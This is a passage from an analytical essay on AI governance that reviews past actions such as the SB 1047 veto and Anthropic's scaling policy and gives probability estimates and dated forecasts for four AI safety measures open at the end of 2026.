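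Freitas-Groff found this pattern for policies that are easy to bargain over, where a weaker version often passes after a defeat. The effect of the veto is therefore the difference between the two laws, plus any delay in the duties they share. Audits are probably the most important part of that difference. An observer in 2024 who compared SB 1047 with no law would have overestimated how much the veto mattered.

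SB 1047 might also have fared worse than its supporters expected. Developers might have challenged it in court, or Congress might have overridden it. If so, the veto may have helped by leading to a law that companies were willing to accept. This is a guess, because we have no evidence from a similar state that enacted the stronger version.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which linked each level of model capability to a set of safeguards. The company said it would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safeguards fell behind. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, defended such policies in a forum post titled "RSPs are pauses done right". Siméon Campos, who ran a safety organisation in France, replied that they were "risk management done wrong". He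 thought the thresholds were too vague and that the policy left too much to the company's judgement.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, 29 months after making the original commitment. Semafor reported that month that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A promise to pause was most needed in that situation, because pausing would hurt the company most then.

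Anthropic never announced that it had paused training under the old policy, which may mean that its safeguards kept up or that the promise was weak. We have better evidence that the policy affected how it released models. In May 2025 the company launched Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections because it could not rule out that the model would help people make biological weapons. It might have added them anyway for fear of bad publicity or lawsuits after an accident, but the policy gave it a written standard to meet.

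The largest effect may have been on other companies. OpenAI published a comparable framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published one in May 2024, days before the Seoul pledge. California's SB 53 now requires the largest developers to do so. Publishing such policies has outlasted the promise that made the first one famous, though another company could have started the practice, since the non-profit evaluator METR was already promoting it.

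### Verdicts then and status now

| Action | Verdict at the time | Status in late 2026 | Best evidence of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| US chip controls, October 2022 | CSIS: "a genuine landmark" | In force; loosened in January 2026, tightened in November | Less computing power in China; effect on Chinese models disputed |
| Biden's executive order, October 2023 | Stanford HAI: "most notable" US initiative of the year | Revoked in January 2025 | Chief AI officers and the renamed US institute remain |
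| Bletchley summit and institutes, November 2023 | Stanford HAI: "a significant global agreement" | Institutes still operate; British and American ones renamed | Testers found flaws, which developers fixed |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | Gibson Dunn: "sweeping consequences far beyond EU borders" | In force; high-risk duties postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | Developers signed a code of practice; main duties untested |
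| Veto of SB 1047, September 2024 | Stanford HAI: the bill "would have set a national precedent" | Weaker law in force since January 2026 | No compulsory audits in California |
| Anthropic's promise to pause, September 2023 | Hubinger: "pauses done right" | Dropped in February 2026 | Stricter safeguards in 2025; rivals published similar policies |

Most of the early verdicts describe how new or prominent an action was, which makes them hard to refute. For example, Biden's order is still the most notable American AI initiative of 2023, even though it has been revoked. A testable verdict would have named an outcome and a date, such as "in 2026 developers will still have to report their largest models to the federal government".

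The sample is too small to give a useful failure rate. If we exclude the veto, which created nothing to repeal, and Anthropic's promise, which was included because it ended, four actions remain. By late November 2026 they had been in force for a total of about 10.7 years, including the order's 15 months, and one had ended. That is a loss of about 9% a year, with a 95% interval from 0.2% to 52%. The interval includes both the 1.4% a year implied by Freitas-Groff's half-life for American referendum policies and rates that would end nearly every AI rule within a decade.

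The rest of the Stanford list for 2024 suggests that early reversals are fairly common. India dropped a requirement that the government approve new AI models less than a month after announcing it. A judge blocked a California law on election deepfakes two weeks after the governor signed it. The British government cancelled £1.3 billion that its predecessor had promised for computing and AI. These are three of 25 entries, but the committee probably chose them because reversals make news, so we can't treat 12% as the rate of reversal either.

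Legal form fits the results better than early praise does. One president could revoke the order and one company could rewrite the promise, but changing the AI Act took a vote of the European Parliament and the agreement of member governments. A random yes-or-no feature would separate the two adopted actions that ended from the three that survived about one time in 16. The pattern would be weak evidence if noticed only afterwards, but it deserves a little more weight because political scientists had already found that agencies with more legal protection from presidents last longer.

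### What two to four years cannot show

An action can outlive its repeal through the people, institutions and habits it leaves behind. The American institute found flaws in an OpenAI product months after the president had revoked the order that came with it. Counting this as an effect of the order, however, assumes that the institute would not have existed without the order. American officials announced the institute at the Bletchley summit, so the order and the summit may each have been enough to create it. In that case, assessing them separately would suggest that neither made a difference, even though together they did.

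A legal power can also remain after a rule made under it is abandoned. When the Trump administration abandoned the worldwide chip rule of January 2025, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 stayed in force. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes how officials used export control law in 2026 to require a licence before Anthropic gave any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. The company could not check its users' nationalities at short notice, so it switched the models off for everybody. On 1 July it restored international access to the more widely used model, with tighter guardrails. The abandoned rule had already restricted exports of some advanced models' weights, the numbers set during training. That may have prepared officials to control models as well as chips, but the power they used was older than the rule and did not depend on it.

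Some of these actions haven't yet had a chance to show their full effects. A safety institute may matter most in the year it first receives a dangerous model, and until then it may seem to have done little more than get a few flaws fixed. The value of chip controls depends on how developers make progress. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* argues that the controls would be useless if better algorithms or more data replaced computing power as the essential ingredient. That has not happened so far, since developers everywhere still compete for chips.

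Harm can be slow to appear too. If the controls lead China to build a chip industry that would not otherwise exist, the United States could lose its lead and its leverage in the 2030s, much as American satellite makers lost business to a European competitor. Huawei's small output makes this look unlikely for now, but a factory that will matter in 2034 may still be under construction, or only budgeted for, in 2026.

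## A worked assessment of actions open at the end of 2026

In December 2026, the outcomes of four recent steps were still unknown: a voluntary accord between the White House and six AI companies, an Illinois bill on audits, a dialogue between the United States and China, and a pledge by two companies to let outside evaluators work inside them. The estimates below are illustrative, and another careful judge would choose different ones, but assigning numbers shows which inputs the ranking depends on.

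### Where each action stood

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI). Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a single page. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) lists the four layers of control the companies promised: controls on models during training and use, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee to review the audits. The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism.

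The accord gained some deadlines on 3 December, when officials met the signatories. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They will only "aim" to have a board committee meet by 31 January. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was weighing whether to give the accord legal force, but on the day of the signing the vice president said the administration would rather work with the companies than regulate them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

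Illinois' Senate Bill 315, the only legislation among the four actions, provides for yearly independent audits of large AI developers from 2028. No audit is due for more than a year, so there are no results to judge.

The US–China dialogue is harder to assess. China's commerce ministry said the two sides held their first AI dialogue within their trade talks in September (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Trump and Xi Jinping then agreed in Washington to set up a channel for AI incidents, and the White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). After the two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions, but no written statement included this (VOA, *US, China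 leaders agree on human control of military SI*). China's foreign ministry mentioned only keeping AI under human control (Centrum.cz, *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*).

The officials' round was a separate event. The Taiwanese report *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (聯合新聞網) gave its date as 27 November. Three days before that date, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as due that month. Whether the officials met is unconfirmed.

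The pledges date from September, when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower development in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Anthropic pledged to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı* reports that both men published new appeals for caution on 30 November and that Chinese experts disagreed with them. The estimates below assume that embedded evaluators have not yet had time to show results at either company.

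Each action needs a claim about the state of affairs it should bring about:

- Accord: outside auditors check the six companies' safety controls, and the companies fix the faults they find.
- SB 315: every large developer undergoes an independent safety audit each year because the law requires it.
- Dialogue: officials in Washington and Beijing can reach each other within hours about a serious AI incident, and do.
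- Pledges: outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI see unreleased models and can report what they find.

### Reference classes and base rates

We can use reference classes to estimate how often actions of a given kind come into operation, and how often those that do have a very large effect. The first estimate needs a different class for each of the four actions. The second starts at 1.4% for all four, the rate derived earlier for effects more than ten times the average.

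The accord is a voluntary promise by companies to governments, and the closest case is the set of commitments that the Biden White House obtained from AI companies in 2023. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed about keeping those commitments. The average score was 53% overall and 17% for protecting model weights from theft. The accord has fewer signatories and nearer deadlines, so a 70% chance that its audits begin in some form seems fair.

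SB 315 is one of several AI laws with a long wait before their main duties start. California's SB 53 took effect on time, but European legislators postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties, and Colorado's legislature postponed that state's AI law from February to June 2026. In December 2025, President Trump also ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Given this record and the order, the chance that SB 315's audits start more or less as written is probably about 60%.

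The reference class for the dialogue is crisis channels between the United States and its rivals. The hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 worked, and both governments used it during the 1967 Arab–Israeli war. China's record is less encouraging. Beijing declined a call from the US defence secretary in February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon. American and Chinese officials discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, but the Biden administration left office without a second round. A 25% chance of a working channel may be too high.

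The pledges belong with the promises AI companies have made about their own conduct. After 29 months, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control superintelligent AI, but dissolved the team less than a year later. Half seems a reasonable starting figure for the pledges.

Multiplying each chance by 1.4% gives base rates of 1.0% for the accord, 0.8% for SB 315, 0.3% for the dialogue and 0.7% for the pledges.

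### Size, duration and contingency

One unit of value here is the total effect of a typical (median) governance action that comes into operation. Each range in the table is meant to have an 80% chance of containing the true value.

| | Accord | SB 315 | Dialogue | Pledges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of coming into operation | 70% | 60% | 25% | 50% |
| Size, in units a year | 3 (1–9) | 4 (1–16) | 10 (1–100) | 6 (1.5–24) |
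| Duration, in years | 3 (1.5–6) | 6 (3–12) | 5 (1.25–20) | 3 (1–9) |
| Contingency | 0.2 (0.1–0.4) | 0.3 (0.15–0.6) | 0.4 (0.2–0.8) | 0.5 (0.25–1) |

The size of each audit scheme's effect depends heavily on who chooses and pays the auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally hired their own auditors, who tended to report pollution just below the legal limit when it was really above. The researchers then assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and checked a sample of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited cut their pollution. Under the accord, companies hire their own auditors and set their own minimum standards, which is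 close to the system that failed in Gujarat. SB 315 gets a slightly higher figure because companies have to comply, and a wider range because its effect depends so much on the details of the audits.

Embedded evaluators could see more than a yearly auditor, including what goes wrong during training, but the pledges cover only two companies. The dialogue has the widest range because the channel would be almost useless in a quiet year but very valuable in a year when one government mistook an accident for an attack. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche imagines AI agents getting into sensitive infrastructure in one country and asks how the other country's government could show that it had not ordered an attack.

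The six-year figure for SB 315 is about how long a rule lasts on average if technology has a 15% chance of defeating it each year. The three-year figure for the pledges is slightly longer than Anthropic's promise to pause lasted. The accord could end when a new president takes office in January 2029, and Congress may replace it before then. The dialogue is part of the trade talks, so a dispute over tariffs or chips could suspend it. The current trade truce lasts only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

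Contingency is lowest for the accord because several of its signatories would probably have hired outside auditors anyway, given the pledges, the European code of practice and the threat of state laws. But the accord and SB 315 are also substitutes for each other, so judging them one at a time may understate their combined effect, as with Biden's order and the Bletchley summit. The table is therefore a better guide to each action alone than to the three American ones as a group.

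### Correcting the estimates

The error in each estimate is the square root of the sum of its ranges' squared errors. Each range's error is the natural logarithm of the factor by which the range extends above its central value, divided by 1.28, because an 80% range extends 1.28 standard deviations either way. SB 315's ranges extend by factors of 4, 2 and 2, so the squared errors are 1.17, 0.29 and 0.29. They add up to about 1.76, which gives an error of 1.3. The rest is the shrinkage calculation described earlier, with a spread of true effects of 1.7.

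| | Accord | SB 315 | Dialogue | Pledges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected effect before correction | 1.3 | 4.3 | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| Error, s | 1.1 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| Weight on the estimate | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.57 |
| Expected effect after correction | 1.6 | 3.5 | 1.9 | 3.3 |
| Chance that it backfires | 25% | 15% | 10% | 15% |
| Expected effect after allowing for harm | 0.8 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
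| Chance of a very large effect, good or bad | 0.02% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.6% |

The correction moved the dialogue from first to third because its estimate was the least reliable. The accord's figure rose a little because its estimate was close to the median, and the average action in the class does about four times as much as the median one.

The harm figures assume that an action that backfires does as much damage as it would otherwise have done good. The accord is the most likely to backfire because it could persuade legislators that binding rules are unnecessary, or give the public false confidence, as top credit ratings did before 2008. SB 315 is aimed at large developers but might favour them because they can afford to comply. According to Baker Botts, Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, has warned that companies may use safety concerns to lobby for rules that keep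 out competitors. A channel to Beijing could carry false reassurance. Embedded evaluators may come to depend on their hosts and hesitate to challenge them. Carmen Segarra, a Federal Reserve Bank of New York examiner assigned to Goldman Sachs, secretly recorded colleagues who seemed reluctant to challenge the bank, and journalists published the recordings in 2014.

None of the four is likely to be pivotal. If their chances are roughly independent, the probability that at least one has a very large effect is about 1.7%.

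### What moves the ranking

SB 315 and the pledges have nearly the same final figure. They would tie if the chance that the Illinois audits begin were 55% instead of 60%. The table shows each action's final figure with its size at either end of its range and everything else unchanged.

| Action | Size at the low end | Central size | Size at the high end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accord | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
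| SB 315 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 5.9 |
| Dialogue | 0.6 | 1.5 | 3.7 |
| Pledges | 1.0 | 2.3 | 5.0 |

Size affects the ranking more than any other input. A plausible value for its size could put any of the four actions first except the accord, which reaches third place at best. The pledges' duration matters almost as much as their size, and contingency matters less because its ranges are narrower. Research on how much good an audit or an incident channel does in a typical year would therefore improve the ranking more than research on the politics of repeal.

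Someone who worries mainly about war between nuclear powers would put the dialogue first. On this view, the worst thing AI could do in the next ten years is start a crisis that neither government understands, and a channel that prevents one such crisis is worth more than decades of audits. Setting the dialogue's size at 100 units a year gives it 3.7, higher than the central figures for the other actions. Chinese experts' support for some kind of incident reporting helps this argument. At a forum in Hong Kong, Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute on AI strategy, rejected calls for a slowdown but suggested compulsory incident reports like those in aviation, according to DonanımHaber. The argument is weaker on whether the channel would work, because these experts do not speak for the officials who would have to use it, and Trump has said he opposes any "globalist regulation" of the technology.

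Supporters of the accord could argue that its main value is the federal law it may lead to. Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026), and if the new majority wants audits, the largest developers will already have agreed to them. A 15% chance of a federal law worth 20 units adds 3 units, which would put the accord first. But the 20 is a guess about a law that nobody has written. With a correction as heavy as the one applied to the dialogue's estimate, the possible law adds only about 1.1 units, and the accord rises to third place. A federal law might also override SB 315, and losing the Illinois audits would offset some of the gain.

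### Hits-based giving

A funder whose ranking of the options is weak can spread money evenly, put it all on the top option, or look for the option with the best chance of an exceptional result. Holden Karnofsky argued for a version of the last approach in *Hits-based Giving* (2016), which he wrote for Open Philanthropy while running it. He compared philanthropy with venture capital and wrote that Open Philanthropy would support work that was more than 90% likely to fail if the expected value was high enough. His examples included the Rockefeller Foundation's support for the agricultural research that led to the Green Revolution and Katharine McCormick's funding of the contraceptive pill.

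Karnofsky doesn't require strong evidence, expert agreement or a high chance of success, because these tend to attract other funders, and a donor who insists on them will often end up where money is least needed. He instead asks staff to learn a subject in depth, consider how important and neglected a problem is, and think about both the best and the worst cases. This fits his 2011 argument against taking rough estimates literally, because a hits-based funder still has to investigate bets closely rather than choose the one with the highest estimate.

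The approach suits a foundation that makes hundreds of grants better than it suits a group choosing between four AI measures. In the venture data described earlier, 6% of start-ups returned more than five times the investment, so an investor needs about 12 independent bets for an even chance of at least one such success. If each governance bet has a 0.6% chance of a very large effect, a funder needs about 115 bets for the same odds. A group that backs only the dialogue should expect to fail, and it will learn very little from that failure about whether it chose well. Investors in a failed start-up lose no more than they put in, whereas a bad law can harm people who never agreed to the risk.

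SB 315 ranks first on expected effect, but the dialogue and the pledges have a slightly higher chance of being pivotal. A large funder with many other projects can reasonably take a hits-based approach and favour those two. A small organisation that needs to see results might prefer SB 315.

The four estimates describe the actions themselves, but it also matters how much one more analyst or campaigner could add to each. Two governments control the dialogue, and outsiders mostly influence it by suggesting wording. The people who decide how the Illinois audits will work are easier to reach, and a campaigner could show them the evidence from Gujarat.

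### Staged commitment

A group can commit staff time in stages, as venture firms do with money. It spends a little now, decides in advance what evidence would justify more, and stops if that evidence does not appear.

| Action | Add effort if | Withdraw if |
|---|---|---|
| Accord | most signatories name an auditor who reports to the board committee, or a bill to give the accord legal force gets a hearing in Congress | fewer than three have named an auditor by 1 March 2027 |
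| SB 315 | the state consults on who may audit and who chooses the auditor | a court suspends the audits or Congress overrides them |
| Dialogue | the governments publish a definition of an incident and name an office at each end | the trade truce lapses and no round takes place by 31 March 2027 |
| Pledges | a contract lets the evaluators publish without the company's approval | neither company has named its evaluators by 30 June 2027 |

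The dialogue shows how valuable waiting can be. Before the Shenzhen summit, Stephen Wu, who founded an investment fund, asked whether a text would define an "incident" and say who sits at each end of the channel, according to The Straits Times. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the governments publish such a text by the end of March. The chance of a working channel might rise to 60% if they do and fall to 10% if they don't, so the average is still 25% (0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 10%). But the dialogue's final figure would be 3.7 with a text, which puts it at the top of the ranking, and 0.6 without one, which puts it at the bottom. Waiting a few months would resolve most of the doubt about its rank, so it makes little sense to commit a large share of the budget to it in December.

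A group that waits, however, loses the chance to influence important choices that are made early. The signatories of the accord are due to have minimum standards by 31 January 2027, and a standard that all six adopt could become the starting point for an American law. An outside group with something useful to say about audits should say it before then, even though the accord ranks last. This takes only a few days' work, and the group can then leave the accord alone.

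Conditions for withdrawing are easier to write before the group has committed any resources, because people tend to defend what they have already invested in. They also prevent the mistake of judging a decision only by its outcome. If the governments publish a good text, the group adds effort in response, and the dialogue later collapses, adding effort was still a reasonable decision, and the group's members should be able to show this from the conditions they wrote down.

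### Forecasts with dates

Nobody will be able to establish in 2028 whether an action was pivotal, so the forecasts below cover intermediate steps that anyone can check. The probabilities are again illustrative.

| Action | Forecast | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Accord | By 31 January 2027 at least four signatories have publicly named the external auditor they hired | 35% |
| Accord | By 31 December 2027 at least one signatory's auditor has published findings or a summary that the auditor wrote | 25% |
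| Accord | By 31 December 2028 a federal law requires outside audits of the developers of the most advanced models | 10% |
| SB 315 | On 1 July 2028 Illinois law requires yearly independent audits of large AI developers, and no court order or federal law prevents it | 60% |
| SB 315 | By 31 December 2028 at least three developers have completed such an audit | 40% |
| SB 315 | By 31 December 2027 another state has enacted yearly independent audits of large AI developers | 25% |
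| Dialogue | By 31 March 2027 either government has confirmed that officials held a further round after September 2026 | 75% |
| Dialogue | By 31 March 2027 the governments have published a text that defines an AI incident and names the office responsible on each side | 30% |
| Dialogue | By 31 December 2028 both governments have confirmed that they used the channel for a real incident | 10% |
| Pledges | By 30 June 2027 both companies have named an outside organisation whose staff work inside the company with access to unreleased models | 45% |
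| Pledges | By 31 December 2027 an embedded evaluator has published criticism of a host company's safeguards and stated that the company could not edit it | 20% |
| Pledges | By 31 December 2028 Anthropic or OpenAI has publicly ended or narrowed its pledge | 35% |

A forecast resolves as "no" if its date passes without public evidence, so secret use of the incident channel would not count. This rule makes some forecasts imperfect measures of what the judge cares about, but it prevents later arguments about them. In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, the Chinese state-media account 玉渊谭天 listed what a reporting system would have to settle: which events governments must report, how quickly, what information they share, and what happens if one fails to comply. A stricter version of the second dialogue forecast could require all four.

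If the probabilities are right, the average Brier score over the twelve forecasts should be about 0.19, though chance alone will often move it between 0.14 and 0.24. Twelve forecasts are therefore too few to show that a judge forecasts well, but a score of 0.35 would clearly suggest a problem with her inputs.

A good time for the first review is 1 February 2027. The accord's second deadline will have passed by then, and the federal Super Intelligence Force is due to finish its report at about the same time, 120 days after Trump announced the force on 4 October. Trump and Xi will also have met again at the G20 summit in Miami, which Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026) dates to 14 and 15 December 2026. Later reviews could take place in July 2027 for the pledges, in January 2028, at the start of the year in which the Illinois audits begin, and in late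 January 2029, when it will be clear which of the four a new president has kept.

### A record that hindsight cannot rewrite

By 2029 the judge will remember giving whatever happened a higher probability than she actually gave it. Her record should therefore contain each probability, the ranges behind it, her reason for choosing each reference class, and the best argument she knew against her ranking. It should also list the actions she considered and left out, so that a later reader can tell whether she chose four promising measures from four candidates or from forty.

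She should never edit an entry. When she changes her mind, she adds a new entry with its own date and says what evidence changed it. For example:

> On 1 February 2027, I lowered my estimate of the chance that dialogue produces a working channel from 25% to 15%, because the truce had lapsed on 10 January and neither side had announced a new round of talks. I would go back to 25% if officials met before the end of March.

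Someone outside the project should hold a copy of the forecasts, because people who control their own records are tempted to tidy them. If the forecasts have to stay private, the forecaster can publish a cryptographic hash of the file, a short string of characters computed from its contents. Changing even a comma produces a different string, so when she releases the file in 2029, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that she wrote those words in 2026.
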